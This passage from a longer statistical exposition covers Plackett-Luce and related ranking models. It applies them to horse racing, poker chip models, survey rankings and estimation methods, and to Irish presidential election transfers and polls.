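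On a larger set of top-three results from the Meadowlands, Harville's formula had a log-likelihood of −2,845.9, against −2,792.9 for Henery's model. If these results cover all 510 races whose sizes Lo and Bacon-Shone list, equal strengths would have given about −3,243. In that case, Harville's formula, which keeps strengths the same at every place, achieves nearly nine tenths of the improvement over chance that Henery's model does.

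The best model for running times varies by location. A normal distribution fitted best in Hong Kong and at the Meadowlands. In Japan, a gamma distribution with r = 4 fitted best, and the normal distribution did worse than Harville's formula. The exponents corresponding to r = 4 are 0.88 for second place and 0.81 for third, so Japanese favourites needed less dampening. Benter also warned that the values differ significantly between racetracks.

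The exponents also depend on the size of the field. In Henery's model, the second-place exponent rises from 0.67 with four runners to 0.79 with fourteen in the Hong Kong races, so a value estimated from large fields dampens differences in strength too little in small fields. Exponents also have less of a computational advantage now that Baker (2019) has found a fast way to calculate outcome probabilities for models of running times.

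### Chips at the final table

Poker players who want to divide the prize money early need to know how likely each finishing order is, because each place has its own prize. In 1986 Mason Malmuth published a method for this, now called the independent chip model (ICM), which is the Plackett-Luce model with chip counts as strengths.

Diaconis and Ethier (2020), in *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM*, compare the Independent Chip Model (ICM) with a simple game. In each round, two players chosen at random bet one chip on a fair coin, and a player with no chips is out. A player's expected number of chips never changes, so the chance of ending with all the chips equals the player's starting share. The ICM gives the same probability of finishing first, so any error it makes in this game is in the probabilities for lower places.

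Suppose three players have 1, 2 and 3 chips. The ICM gives the leader a 2/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 2/5 = 15% chance of going out first, but the exact chance in the one-chip game is 12.7%. The relative error grows when one player dominates. With chips split 1, 1 and 298, the leader goes out first about once in 3 million games, but the ICM gives about once in 45,000. Diaconis and Ethier prove that, with N chips in total, this chance shrinks like 1/N³, while the ICM's figure shrinks like 1/N². They find no simple explanation for the cube.

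The ICM underrates the leader's chance of second place, the opposite of the error at the racetrack. At the 2019 World Series of Poker, the last three players had 67.6, 120.4 and 326.8 million chips. The leader would go out first 5.1% of the time in the one-chip game, compared with 7.5% under the ICM. No single exponent would match the game's odds for second place, because the exponent needed ranges from about 1.2 to 1.4 depending on who wins. A dampening exponent below 1 would make the predictions worse.

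The difference has little effect on the payouts. With prizes of $10 million, $6 million and $4 million, the player with the fewest chips receives $5.325 million under the ICM, about $54,000 more than under the one-chip game. Dividing the prize money in proportion to chips is much worse, since it gives the leader $12.7 million, more than the first prize.

Real players do not bet one chip at a time, and the size of the bets can reverse the error. Diaconis and Ethier list three variants of the game, all of which keep the same chances of winning. The two players can bet everything the poorer one has, or a random number of chips up to that amount. Alternatively, one player takes the other's whole stack, with a probability equal to that player's share of their combined chips. We can work out all the cases for stacks of 1, 2 and 3:

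| Rule | Chance that the leader goes out first |
|---|---|
| One chip per bet | 12.7% |
| Random bet, up to everything the poorer player has | 14.8% |
| ICM (Plackett-Luce) | 15.0% |
| Everything the poorer player has | 16.1% |
| One player takes both stacks | 21.7% |

The chances of winning are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 in every row. We therefore cannot work out the chances of the other places from the first-place chances unless we also know how the contest is played.

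In the Plackett-Luce model, extra strength always makes last place less likely. But in the game where players bet all they can, a player can sometimes reduce the chance of going out first by throwing chips away, according to a result by Angel and Holmes described in *All In* (He and Holmes, 2024). *All In* proves a weaker rule, that a player with fewer chips is always more likely to go out first than a player with more. The paper shows by computer that the gap between the two players' chances of going out within four rounds is always at least 37/648, or 5.7 percentage points. The game continues past the fourth round with probability at most 1/16, and the richer player then goes out first with probability at most 4/5, so later rounds can narrow the gap by at most 5 points.

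Diaconis and Ethier recommend starting with the ICM and multiplying its probabilities by a degree-six polynomial that they fitted to exact results for 300 chips. This correction reproduces the one-chip game, which may not resemble poker. They suggest comparing all these models with tournament records and would not be surprised if every one proved inadequate.

### Do people get careless further down the list?

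In surveys that ask people to rank products or policies, economists usually describe each alternative by its attributes and estimate a weight for each attribute. An alternative's utility u is the weighted sum of its attributes, and the Plackett-Luce model gives the probability of each ranking from these utilities. The probabilities depend only on the product βu, where β is lower when answers are noisier, so noisier answers produce smaller estimated weights.

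If one set of strengths governs every position, the weights estimated from first choices alone, from first and second choices, and from whole rankings should differ only by sampling error. In 1982 Chapman and Staelin found that the weights often change significantly as the analysis includes more ranks. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that they often shrink steadily with each extra rank, as if respondents became less certain about their lower choices. Most researchers thought this happened because ranking many objects is tiring, and some built models, closely related to Benter's, in which noise grows with rank.

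Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, offer another explanation for the shrinkage. It can arise even when people rank with perfect consistency, if their noise does not have the Gumbel distribution. In one of their examples, three alternatives have utilities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. Each person adds normal noise, with the same variance as Gumbel noise, to these utilities once and reports the resulting order. With an unlimited sample, the Plackett-Luce model fitted to first choices gives utilities of 2.33 and 1.30 for the first two alternatives, relative to the third. Fitted to full rankings, it gives 1.97 and 0.95, which are 15% and 27% lower.

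The fit to first choices reproduces how often each alternative comes first, while the fit to full rankings mainly reproduces how often each comes in the top two. If the noise distribution is wrong, no single set of strengths can do both. The full-ranking fit's error is small for the leader, whose predicted share of first choices is 66.7% compared with a true share of 68.6%.

Horse racing supports this explanation. The odds for second place flatten there too, although fatigue with a ranking task cannot be the cause, and Henery's model accounts for the flattening with one normally distributed running time per horse. The second-place odds in Yan and Yoo's example match dampening exponents between 0.61 and 0.67, and Lo and Bacon-Shone found 0.67 for four-horse races. An exponent below 1 is therefore weak evidence of careless ranking, even when the flattening is large.

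A change in noise alone would multiply all the utility gaps at a given rank by the same factor. Another of Yan and Yoo's examples uses uniformly distributed noise. When full rankings replace first choices, the gap between the second and third alternatives shrinks from 1.27 to 0.88, but the gap between the first and second grows slightly, from 0.94 to 0.96. They note that some surveys have found certain gaps widening while other weights shrank. Growing noise would not easily produce this pattern.

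None of this rules out real fatigue, and the two causes may operate together. A later method, from Yan and Yoo's *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data* (2019), avoids the issue by assuming only that people rank an alternative with higher underlying utility above one with lower utility more often than below it. The estimator finds the relative weights of attributes without assuming a particular noise distribution and allows noise to differ between people. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many respondents. Because it recovers only relative weights, it cannot show whether choices become noisier down the list.

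### Ranking from the bottom

Luce's result that the model cannot hold both for choosing the best first and for rejecting the worst first, unless all strengths are equal, also matters for these tests. An analyst who assumes the wrong direction will make wrong predictions. Suppose A, B and C have strengths 2, 1 and 1, and voters choose the best first. The rankings then have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Probability |
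|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/4 |
| A, C, B | 1/4 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 |
| B, C, A | 1/12 |
| C, B, A | 1/12 |

A comes last with probability 1/6, and B and C each come last with probability 5/12. An analyst who believed that voters reject the worst first would infer rejection strengths in the ratio 2 : 5 : 5 from these probabilities. Under this bottom-up model, voters would reject A before B with probability 2/(2 + 5) = 2/7, so B would finish above A on 28.6% of ballots. The true probability is 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3. The error is larger among voters who put C last, because the bottom-up model still gives 2/7 but the table gives (1/6)/(5/12) = 2/5.

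The direction of ranking is another possible cause of flattening. Take candidates A, B and C with strengths 8, 4 and 2, and suppose voters reject the worst first, with constant rejection strengths of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. A comes first on 61% of ballots, B on 29% and C on 10%. The odds of B over C are 2.7 to 1 for first place, but only 1.7 to 1 for second place when A comes first. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.51, and the exponents are lower still when B or C comes first. A survey analyst would conclude that these voters became careless after their first choice, although their rejection strengths stayed constant.

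Fitting the model to reversed rankings can show whether the odds flatten because voters reject the worst first or because of normal noise. If voters reject the worst first with constant strengths, the model fits the reversed rankings exactly, with every exponent equal to 1. Normal noise is symmetric, so it flattens the odds in either direction.

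## Estimating strengths from observed rankings

Real ballots don't include the strengths, so an analyst has to estimate them by finding the values that make the observed ballots most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood.

### The likelihood and its single peak

Suppose four voters rank three candidates. Two vote A, B, C, one votes A, C, B, and one votes B, A, C. Let a, b and c be the candidates' strengths. Each ballot contains two choices, one from all three candidates and one from the two that remain. Multiplying the eight choice probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

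log-likelihood = 4 log a + 3 log b + log c − 4 log(a + b + c) − 3 log(b + c) − log(a + c).

The positive terms count how often voters picked each candidate while others were still available. The negative terms count how often voters chose from each set of candidates. They chose from all three four times, from B and C three times, and from A and C once. For any set of ballots, each filled place adds the log strength of the chosen alternative and subtracts the log of the total strength of the alternatives available for that place.

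The slope of the log-likelihood in A's log strength is the number of times voters picked A minus the expected number under the model. Raising A's log strength raises the expected number, so the slope keeps falling. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) proves that the log-likelihood bends downward along every direction in log strengths, provided the candidates don't split into two groups with no comparisons between them. It therefore has at most one peak, where the observed and expected numbers of picks are equal for every candidate.

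### Hunter's update

We can't usually solve for the peak directly, because each logarithm of a sum ties several strengths together. Hunter's method replaces each term of the form −log(sum) with a straight line that touches it at the current estimates and lies below it everywhere else. The strengths then separate, and the best new value for alternative i is

(number of times voters picked i) ÷ (sum of 1/(total current strength) over all menus that contained i).

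The replacement never exceeds the log-likelihood and equals it at the current estimates, so a step that raises the replacement also raises the log-likelihood.

In the example, we can start everyone with a share of 1/3. A was on four menus with total strength 1 and one menu with total strength 2/3, so its new strength is 4/(4 + 1.5) = 0.727. B's is 3/(4 + 4.5) = 0.353, and C's is 1/(4 + 4.5 + 1.5) = 0.1. Dividing all three by their sum gives the first round in the table.

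| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.616 | 0.299 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.691 | 0.238 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.211 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.179 | 0.056 |
| Limit | 0.767 | 0.178 | 0.055 |

The four ballots are 13 times as probable under the final strengths as under equal strengths. C has a share of 5.5% even though no voter ranked it first, because one voter ranked it above B.

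Hunter also fitted the model to the 2002 NASCAR season, with 83 drivers and 36 races. The method needed 26 iterations and about 0.2 million arithmetic operations. A version of Newton's method took fewer iterations but 14 million operations, because it inverts a large matrix at each iteration.

### Estimates that run off to infinity

A finite estimate exists only if, for every way of splitting the alternatives into two groups, some member of each group finishes above a member of the other at least once. Ford published this condition in 1957. In the example, C never finishes above A, but the condition still holds because C beats B on one ballot and B beats A on another.

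Suppose the voter who chose A, C, B had voted A, B, C instead. C is now last on every ballot. If A is three times as strong as B, the four ballots have a combined probability of 4.5% when C's share is 5%, and 8.9% when it is 1%. As C's share approaches zero, the probability approaches 10.5% without reaching it, so the estimate of C's log strength goes to minus infinity. Hunter's update sets C's strength to zero in the first round because C has no picks. Butler points out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that some estimated probabilities then equal exactly 0 or 1. Here the estimates imply that C will never beat A, which four ballots are too few to establish.

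The same thing happens at the top when one alternative dominates. A leader with a 99% share has a 37% chance of coming first on all 100 ballots, which makes its estimated strength infinite. Large gaps lower down also cause failures. If C is 100 times as strong as D, there is a 61% chance that 50 complete ballots all rank C above D. The ballots then show the order of the two but put no upper limit on the ratio of their strengths. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) builds on a theorem by Simons and Yao, which guarantees finite estimates with high probability if there are enough comparisons and the range of strengths is small.

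Analysts can drop the alternatives that cause the problem, as Hunter did with four NASCAR drivers who came last in every race they entered. The software of Turner and colleagues instead adds artificial comparisons between each alternative and a hypothetical one. If we credit each candidate with half a win and half a loss against such an opponent, and C is always last, the estimated shares become 69%, 29% and 2.5%. C's estimate is now finite, and A is 2.4 times as strong as B instead of 3 times, because the artificial results pull all strengths towards equality. A Bayesian prior has a similar effect. With few ballots, the estimated concentration at the top therefore depends partly on how much weight the analyst gave to the artificial results or the prior.

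If the strengths lie within a bounded range, estimating them takes little data. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), when an analyst compares random pairs from n alternatives, the estimates of all the strengths become accurate together once each alternative has met on the order of log n opponents. For 10,000 alternatives, log n is about 9, though the number of opponents needed may be larger by a constant factor.

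### What first choices leave out

Often we see only the winner of each contest or the product each shopper bought. In *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons*, Fan, Lou and colleagues (2022) studied people's single choices from menus of a fixed size. They proved that the error in the estimated log strengths shrinks like one over the square root of the number of menus on which an item appears, up to logarithmic factors. Full rankings of the same menus give the same rate.

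Even when the rate is the same, the amount of data needed can differ greatly. If all items are equally strong, we can calculate from the curvature of the log-likelihood that a full ranking of three items gives as much information as 1.75 first choices. A full ranking of five gives as much as 3.4, and a full ranking of ten as much as 7.9.

The loss is greater when one alternative dominates, and Fan and colleagues limit how far one can dominate by assuming a fixed range of strengths. Suppose a leader has a 90% share and four equal rivals have 2.5% each. Among 1,000 first choices, each rival gets about 25. The 95% margin of error for the ratio between two rivals' strengths is then a factor of about 1.7 either way, so we can't reliably rank such rivals unless their strengths differ by more than that. If the same 1,000 people rank every alternative, each pair of rivals is compared 1,000 times,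 and the margin is a factor of 1.13 or less. First choices alone would need a sample at least 20 times as large to match this.

A shortcut for full ballots is to split each one into all its pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model to them. The estimates approach the correct strengths as the number of ballots grows, but pairs from the same ballot are not independent. With five equally strong candidates, treating the ten pairs as independent comparisons overstates the information in a ballot by 84%.

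### Ballots with missing places

Truncated ballots lose information, and they also bias the estimates if the analyst uses the wrong formula. A voter who lists only two of five candidates has also ranked the other three below them. Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2018) note in *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND* that leaving the unlisted candidates out of the denominators treats the last listed candidate as if it came last overall.

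In *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017) use the term "coarsening" for the process that turns a full ranking into a partial one. They study coarsening that hides certain places regardless of who occupies them. In their example, A, B and C have strengths 14, 5 and 1, and we see only the top two of each ranking. An analyst who mistakenly treats these pairs as ordinary paired comparisons gets the figures in the last column.

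| Pair | True chance that the first beats the second | Chance in the observed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 74% | 71% |
| A, C | 93% | 76% |
| B, C | 83% | 56% |

C appears in the data only when it has done unusually well, so it looks much stronger than it is. Even with unlimited data, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these pairs gives shares of about 58%, 23% and 18%, while the true shares are 70%, 25% and 5%. The correct likelihood includes the missing candidate in the denominators and recovers the true shares from the same ballots.

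The three stay in the same order. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that for Plackett-Luce rankings, hiding places in this way never reverses which of two alternatives wins more often in the observed pairs. This doesn't hold for all distributions. If 80% of people rank A first and 20% rank it last, but we see only second and third places, A loses every pair in which it appears.

They also tested the effect on the 5,000 complete sushi rankings. They reduced each person's ranking to a single pair, taken either from the same two places for everyone or from two places chosen at random. They then ran about a dozen ranking methods on these pairs and compared each method's result with its result on all the pairs. Random places, which introduce no bias, gave results closer to those from the full data, and the methods performed about equally well. In simulations, the task was hardest when the two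 visible places were next to each other.

On real ballots, a voter may stop ranking because every remaining candidate seems equally bad. Which candidates are left unranked then depends on the candidates themselves as well as the places, and the guarantee about order no longer applies.

### How sure we can be of a rank

Someone choosing a university or hospital may want to know its rank rather than its strength. In *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, Chandra and Xie (2025) explain why standard methods for measuring uncertainty fail for ranks. A rank is a whole number that can jump when two nearly equal strengths change slightly, so the central limit theorem does not apply to estimated ranks.

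Fan and colleagues work with differences in log strength instead. They simulate the likely size of the largest error among these differences and use it to build confidence intervals that hold for all the differences at once. An item's best possible rank is then one plus the number of items that are clearly stronger, and its worst is n minus the number that are clearly weaker. In the example with a 90% leader, 1,000 first choices would be enough to establish that the leader is first, but each rival could still rank anywhere from second to fifth.

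The simulation is reliable only in large samples. Chandra and Xie's method works for any sample size if the model is correct. It treats each choice as the result of a hidden random number and keeps every ranking that could have produced the data with some plausible set of hidden numbers. With two items, for example, suppose A is chosen whenever a hidden number between 0 and 1 falls below A's share. If A wins 7 of 10 choices, A's share must lie between the seventh and eighth smallest of the ten hidden numbers. We don't know these numbers, but we know their distribution, which puts A's share between 35% and 93% with 95% confidence. This range includes 50%, so either item could be the stronger one. If A wins 70 of 100, the range is 60% to 79%, and only the order with A first remains. With more items there are too many rankings to check, so the method considers only those that don't reverse too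 many pairs in the estimated order, which slightly lowers the guaranteed coverage.

### Blocs that ballots cannot identify

When voters' preferences differ, an analyst may fit a mixture of k blocs. A ballot's probability is then the average of its probabilities in the blocs, weighted by bloc size. Gormley and Murphy's algorithm alternates between calculating how likely each ballot is to come from each bloc and updating each bloc's strengths with the ballots weighted by those probabilities. The log-likelihood contains the logarithm of a sum over blocs, so it can have several peaks, and the result can depend on the starting point.

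Two different sets of blocs may also produce exactly the same ballots, a problem that more data cannot solve. This can happen with three candidates when B and C are equally strong in every bloc.

| Electorate | Bloc | Fraction of voters | Shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 20% | 20%, 40%, 40% |
| 1 | Second | 80% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 2 | First | 70% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| 2 | Second | 30% | 80%, 10%, 10% |

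In both electorates, A comes first on 52% of ballots, second on 29.3% and third on 18.7%, and B and C are interchangeable. Each of the six rankings therefore has the same probability in both electorates, so no number of ballots could distinguish the electorates. Yet in electorate 1 a fifth of voters favour B and C over A, while in electorate 2 A is the strongest candidate for everyone.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that such pairs exist whenever there are at most 2k − 1 alternatives. Their proof uses blocs like these, in which all alternatives but one are equally strong. A ballot's probability then depends only on where it ranks the remaining one, so there are too few distinct probabilities to determine all the blocs. With two blocs, the problem cannot occur when there are four or more alternatives.

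They also prove a weaker but more useful guarantee, called generic identifiability. The blocs are uniquely determined except at certain parameter values, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. With m ≥ 6 alternatives, this holds for up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! blocs, which is 2 blocs for six alternatives, 6 for eight and 24 for ten. Parameter values near the exceptions can still make the blocs hard to tell apart in a real sample.

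Gormley and Murphy fitted four blocs to ballots for five Irish candidates, a case that neither guarantee covers. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that a different set of blocs might fit those ballots equally well. The problem is clearer in the three-bloc electorate with a Condorcet cycle described earlier. Three candidates have six rankings and so five free probabilities, which are too few to determine the eight numbers that describe three blocs.

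Separate paired comparisons contain even less information about blocs. Fang and colleagues report that two Bradley-Terry blocs are generically identifiable if there are at least five alternatives and people compare every pair, but that there are exceptions.

### Letting similar items share a strength

A mixture has a separate strength for every item in every bloc, so with many items there are many strengths to estimate. Santi, Friel and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data*, reduce this number by sorting the items into blocks as well. Within a bloc of rankers, all items in a block have the same strength, but a block's strength can differ between blocs. In the earlier model of Johnson and colleagues, each bloc could group the items differently. Here every bloc uses the same grouping, so we can directly compare how two blocs treat the same items. The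 method estimates the numbers of blocs and blocks from the data.

Santi and colleagues first tested it on simulated rankings of 160 items by 120 rankers, with three blocs and four blocks. They ran the fitting algorithm on each data set twice, from different starting points, and counted a success if both runs gave the same numbers of groups. They succeeded on 31 of 32 data sets when neighbouring groups differed in strength by a factor of about 3. When the factor was about 1.6, they succeeded on 1 of 16 data sets if each ranker listed only the top 16 items, and on 9 of 16 if each listed 64.

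They also scored how well the method recovered the true groups, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With equal-sized groups and a factor of about 2, the average score rose from 0.78 to 0.99 when the lists grew from 16 to 64 items. These averages include only data sets that succeeded, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, especially for the short lists. The simulated data came from the same model, so the test shows how much data the method needs but not whether real items fall into blocks.

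A test on real data used 2,617 tumour samples as rankers and 1,247 genes as items, ranked by how active each gene was in the sample. Each sample contributed its top 500 genes. The method found 19 groups of samples and 259 blocks of genes, which needs 4,921 strengths. A mixture without blocks found 12 groups and needed 14,964 strengths. The smaller model also scored better on a measure of how well it would predict repeated rankings of the same samples. Most sample groups matched a single type of tissue. One block of ten genes was the strongest in both a lung cancer group and a head-and-neck cancer group, both of which consisted of squamous-cell cancers.

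### Reading the estimates

A fitted strength is meaningful only relative to other strengths from the same fit. Hunter reports NASCAR drivers' log strengths relative to a reference driver who entered one race. Drivers who entered all 36 races therefore have standard errors of about 1.05, mostly because of uncertainty about the reference driver's strength. Turner and colleagues' software calculates "quasi standard errors", which do not depend on the choice of reference.

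The driver with the highest estimate came fourth in the only race he entered. His estimated log strength is 4.15, compared with 2.08 for Mark Martin, who entered every race and finished 12th on average. Taken literally, these estimates make the first driver eight times as strong as Martin. But if the drivers' errors are roughly independent, the standard error of the difference in log strength is about 1.2, and the 95% range for the ratio of their strengths is from slightly below 1 to about 80. A list sorted by estimated strength can put the alternatives with the least data at the top.

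Strengths also do not measure welfare. If A is twice as strong as B, a voter ranks A above B two times in three, but A would not necessarily make the voter's life twice as good. We also can't tell from strengths which of two blocs cares more, because rankings do not separate strong preferences from low noise. Strengths have no natural zero either, so a voter who likes all five candidates and one who detests them all can have identical strengths. We therefore can't add up strengths across voters to find which winner would leave them best off.

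## Fits to real ballots and election polls

If one set of strengths governs a whole ballot, strengths estimated from first choices should also predict lower preferences. Ireland elects its president with ranked ballots and publishes how eliminated candidates' votes transfer to the others, so we can check this prediction against the official totals.

### The 1997 Irish presidential election

Five candidates stood in 1997, and 1,269,836 people cast valid votes. Gormley and Murphy reproduce the count.

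| Candidate | Backing | First preferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary McAleese | Fianna Fáil | 574,424 | 45.2% |
| Mary Banotti | Fine Gael | 372,002 | 29.3% |
| Rosemary Scallon | Independent | 175,458 | 13.8% |
| Adi Roche | Labour | 88,423 | 7.0% |
| Derek Nally | Independent | 59,529 | 4.7% |

The squared shares add up to 0.317, so the effective number of candidates is about 3.2, close to the 3.0 of our five-candidate example.

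Nobody had a majority. Scallon, Roche and Nally together had fewer votes than Banotti, so officials eliminated all three at once. Of their 323,410 ballots, 257,349 could transfer, each going to McAleese or Banotti, whichever the voter had ranked higher. If all voters drew their rankings from a single urn, the odds of drawing McAleese before Banotti would be 574,424 to 372,002, whoever the voter had already listed. McAleese should therefore have received 60.7% of the transfers. She received 131,835, or 51.2%, about 24,000 fewer than the model predicted. With this many ballots, the standard error is only about 0.1 percentage points.

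The other 66,061 ballots, a fifth of the total, ranked neither McAleese nor Banotti, so they could not transfer. The 60.7% prediction still holds for ballots of different lengths, provided that where voters stop ranking is unrelated to their preferences. Otherwise, the transfers may misrepresent what the eliminated candidates' supporters thought of the two finalists. But McAleese's total would reach the model's prediction only if about 98% of the voters who ranked neither finalist had preferred her.

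The model's failure is hard to see in the final totals. McAleese finished with 58.7% of the ballots that ranked either finalist, only two points below the model's figure. But 79% of those ballots had McAleese or Banotti in first place, and the model's strengths were estimated from those same first places, so only the transfers test the model on new information.

### Transfers in 1945 and 2011

The presidential elections of 1945 and 2011 also ended with a contest between the two leading candidates after transfers. The table gives the leader's share of the transfers in each. The last column shows the lowest and highest that share could have been if the non-transferable ballots had all gone to one finalist or all to the other.

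| Election | Leader and runner-up | Model | Actual | Ballots that could not transfer | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | O'Kelly, Mac Eoin | 62% | 19% | 32% | 13–45% |
| 1997 | McAleese, Banotti | 61% | 51% | 20% | 41–61% |
| 2011 | Higgins, Gallagher | 58% | 71% | 24% | 54–78% |

The 1945 result rules out a single urn no matter what the missing preferences were. It is also the cleanest of these three tests because only one candidate, Patrick McCartan, was eliminated, so every transfer was a second choice. Two opposition parties supported McCartan, and his voters overwhelmingly preferred the other opposition candidate to O'Kelly, whose party was in government.

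Dampening exponents, which are below 1 and pull the odds towards even, cannot fix the model. The racetrack value of 0.76 would lower the 1997 prediction to 58%, closing about a quarter of the gap. No positive exponent can bring the leader's share below 50%, where it was in 1945, and only an exponent well above 1 could produce the 71% seen in 2011. The errors go in both directions because they depend on whose supporters are transferring.

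Gormley and Murphy describe McAleese and Scallon as the more conservative candidates in the 1997 election, and Banotti, Roche and Nally as the liberal ones. If 64% of Scallon's transfers went to McAleese and 64% of Roche's and Nally's went to Banotti, the total would match the actual count. We can't check this from the official figures, because the officials transferred all three candidates' votes together, but opinion polls record individual rankings.

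### Four blocs in a poll

Gormley and Murphy analysed a poll that Irish Marketing Surveys took on 2 October 1997, about four weeks before the election. Interviewers asked 1,100 people to rank the candidates, and 1,083 remained after the researchers removed those who did not intend to vote. The poll also recorded age, sex, marital status, social class, type of area and satisfaction with the government.

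Their model has several voting blocs, each with its own strengths, and one set of dampening exponents shared by all blocs. A voter's characteristics affect the probability of belonging to each bloc but not the strengths within it, so two people with the same characteristics can belong to different blocs. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018), in *Mixtures of Experts Models*, call a model of this form a simple mixture of experts.

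Gormley and Murphy chose the number of blocs and the relevant characteristics using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes every extra parameter. They tried one to five blocs, and the best model had four and used only age and satisfaction with the government. Because no one-bloc model was among the five best, we can calculate from the published scores that four blocs make a typical ballot at least 9% more probable than one bloc does, even if the one-bloc model also uses dampening exponents.

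The largest of the four blocs favoured McAleese, with some support for Banotti. Another favoured McAleese and Scallon. A third favoured Banotti and spread the rest of its support fairly evenly. The smallest favoured Roche, who was popular early in the campaign. Nally had little support in any bloc, having entered the race three days before the poll.

The published coefficients also give the probability that a voter belongs to each bloc. Gormley and Murphy rescaled age to run from 0 to 1, so the table compares the two ends of the age range.

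| Voter | McAleese and Scallon | Roche | McAleese | Banotti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest, satisfied with government | 16% | 44% | 31% | 9% |
| Oldest, satisfied | 26% | 0.4% | 49% | 24% |
| Youngest, dissatisfied | 6% | 43% | 15% | 37% |
| Oldest, dissatisfied | 8% | 0.3% | 18% | 74% |

The effect of age on support for Roche is the most secure. From the youngest to the oldest voter, the odds of belonging to the Roche bloc rather than the McAleese–Scallon bloc fall by a factor of about 170, with a 95% interval that puts the factor at 20 or more. (The paper says 100 because it rounds the ratio to 0.01.) Dissatisfied voters had about ten times the odds of satisfied voters of belonging to the Banotti bloc rather than the McAleese–Scallon bloc. This makes sense because Banotti's party led the opposition, but the estimates behind the figure are imprecise. The evidence is weak for Gormley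 and Murphy's conclusion that people with an opinion about the government, good or bad, leaned towards McAleese, because the intervals for that effect include no effect.

The number of blocs found depends on the information used. In an earlier analysis of the same poll, the researchers used only the rankings and found two blocs. One resembled the large McAleese bloc, and the other gave every candidate equal support. They interpret the equal-support bloc as a mix of small blocs and unusual ballots. The blocs also changed quickly. Support for Roche collapsed during the campaign, so an exit poll on election day showed no Roche bloc.

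### Careful voters and larger fields

The estimated dampening exponents in the four-bloc model were 0.99 for second place, 0.97 for third and 0.99 for fourth, with standard errors of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. Gormley and Murphy conclude that voters chose their lower preferences as carefully as their first, and that a mixture of plain Plackett-Luce models would be adequate for this poll. The racetrack values of 0.76 and 0.62 are more than two standard errors below these estimates.

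A single urn fitted to the 1997 count would need an exponent of about 0.11 to match the transfers. The poll suggests that the exponent is this low because supporters of the eliminated candidates had different preferences from everyone else, not because voters had hardly thought about their second choices, as the totals alone might suggest. However, the poll and the count are a month apart, and we don't know what exponents a single-bloc model would have given for the poll.

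The same researchers did find exponents below 1 in an Irish election with more candidates, and they suggest that people are less certain when they rank a longer list. Normal noise is an unlikely cause, since in Henery's racing model the second-place exponent rises towards 1 as the field grows. But if a longer list also divides voters into more small groups than the model has blocs, the unmodelled differences between those groups could lower the exponents even when every voter ranks carefully.

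### A single urn that predicts as well

Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, used the same poll and obtained a result that seems to contradict the four blocs. They kept the 807 people who had ranked all five candidates and divided them into 60 groups by sex, marital status, social class and whether they lived in a rural area. They then fitted three models to part of the data and tested them on the rest:

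- A single Plackett-Luce model, with four free strengths for everyone.
- A separate set of strengths for each group, with 240 free strengths in all.
- A low-rank model, which also gives each group its own strengths but penalises the fit unless a few underlying patterns can generate all of them.

The single-urn and low-rank models tied for the best predictions. Both did much better than the model with separate strengths for each group, which had to estimate four numbers per group from an average of 13 voters, minus those held out for testing.

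The 60 groups are defined by the four characteristics that Gormley and Murphy's selection procedure dropped, and don't use the two it kept, age and satisfaction with the government. The low-rank model therefore had little useful information about which bloc a voter belonged to, so we would expect it to tie with the single urn, given Gormley and Murphy's result.

Neither of the tied models allows for hidden blocs of voters. In the low-rank model, all voters in a demographic group draw from the same urn, even if they disagree strongly. Suppose each of the 60 groups is split evenly between the two blocs from the earlier example of pairwise questions, with strengths 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C in one bloc and 1, 2 and 4 in the other. All the groups then have the same distribution of ballots, so separate strengths for each group can't improve on a single urn. But the best-fitting single urn wrongly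 gives B 35% of first choices, more than A or C, when only 29% of voters put B first.

Even the correct two-bloc model would make a typical ballot in this example only 2% more probable than the best single urn does. An average score on a few hundred held-out ballots could easily miss that difference. If the two models tie, a single urn may be good enough to predict the next ballot, but the tie is weak evidence that voters share one set of strengths.

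When Negahban and colleagues fitted the low-rank model to all 807 voters, one of its two main patterns favoured McAleese and the other favoured Roche. The estimated strengths differed clearly between married groups and divorced or widowed ones, and differed less by social class. Part of the marital difference may reflect age, which the model did not include.

The amount of data about each person also matters. Negahban and colleagues converted 7,200 people's ratings of 100 jokes to rankings and gave each person a separate row of strengths. The single urn predicted best when trained on only a few jokes per person, but the low-rank model did better with more. An election with five candidates gives each voter at most four choices to make, which is very little data for learning an individual's taste.

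### The psychologists' election

The American Psychological Association's 1980 presidential election produced 15,449 ballots, each ranking up to five candidates, whom statisticians call A to E. In *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*, Mollica and Tardella (2015) fitted Plackett-Luce mixtures of one to twelve groups to all the ballots.

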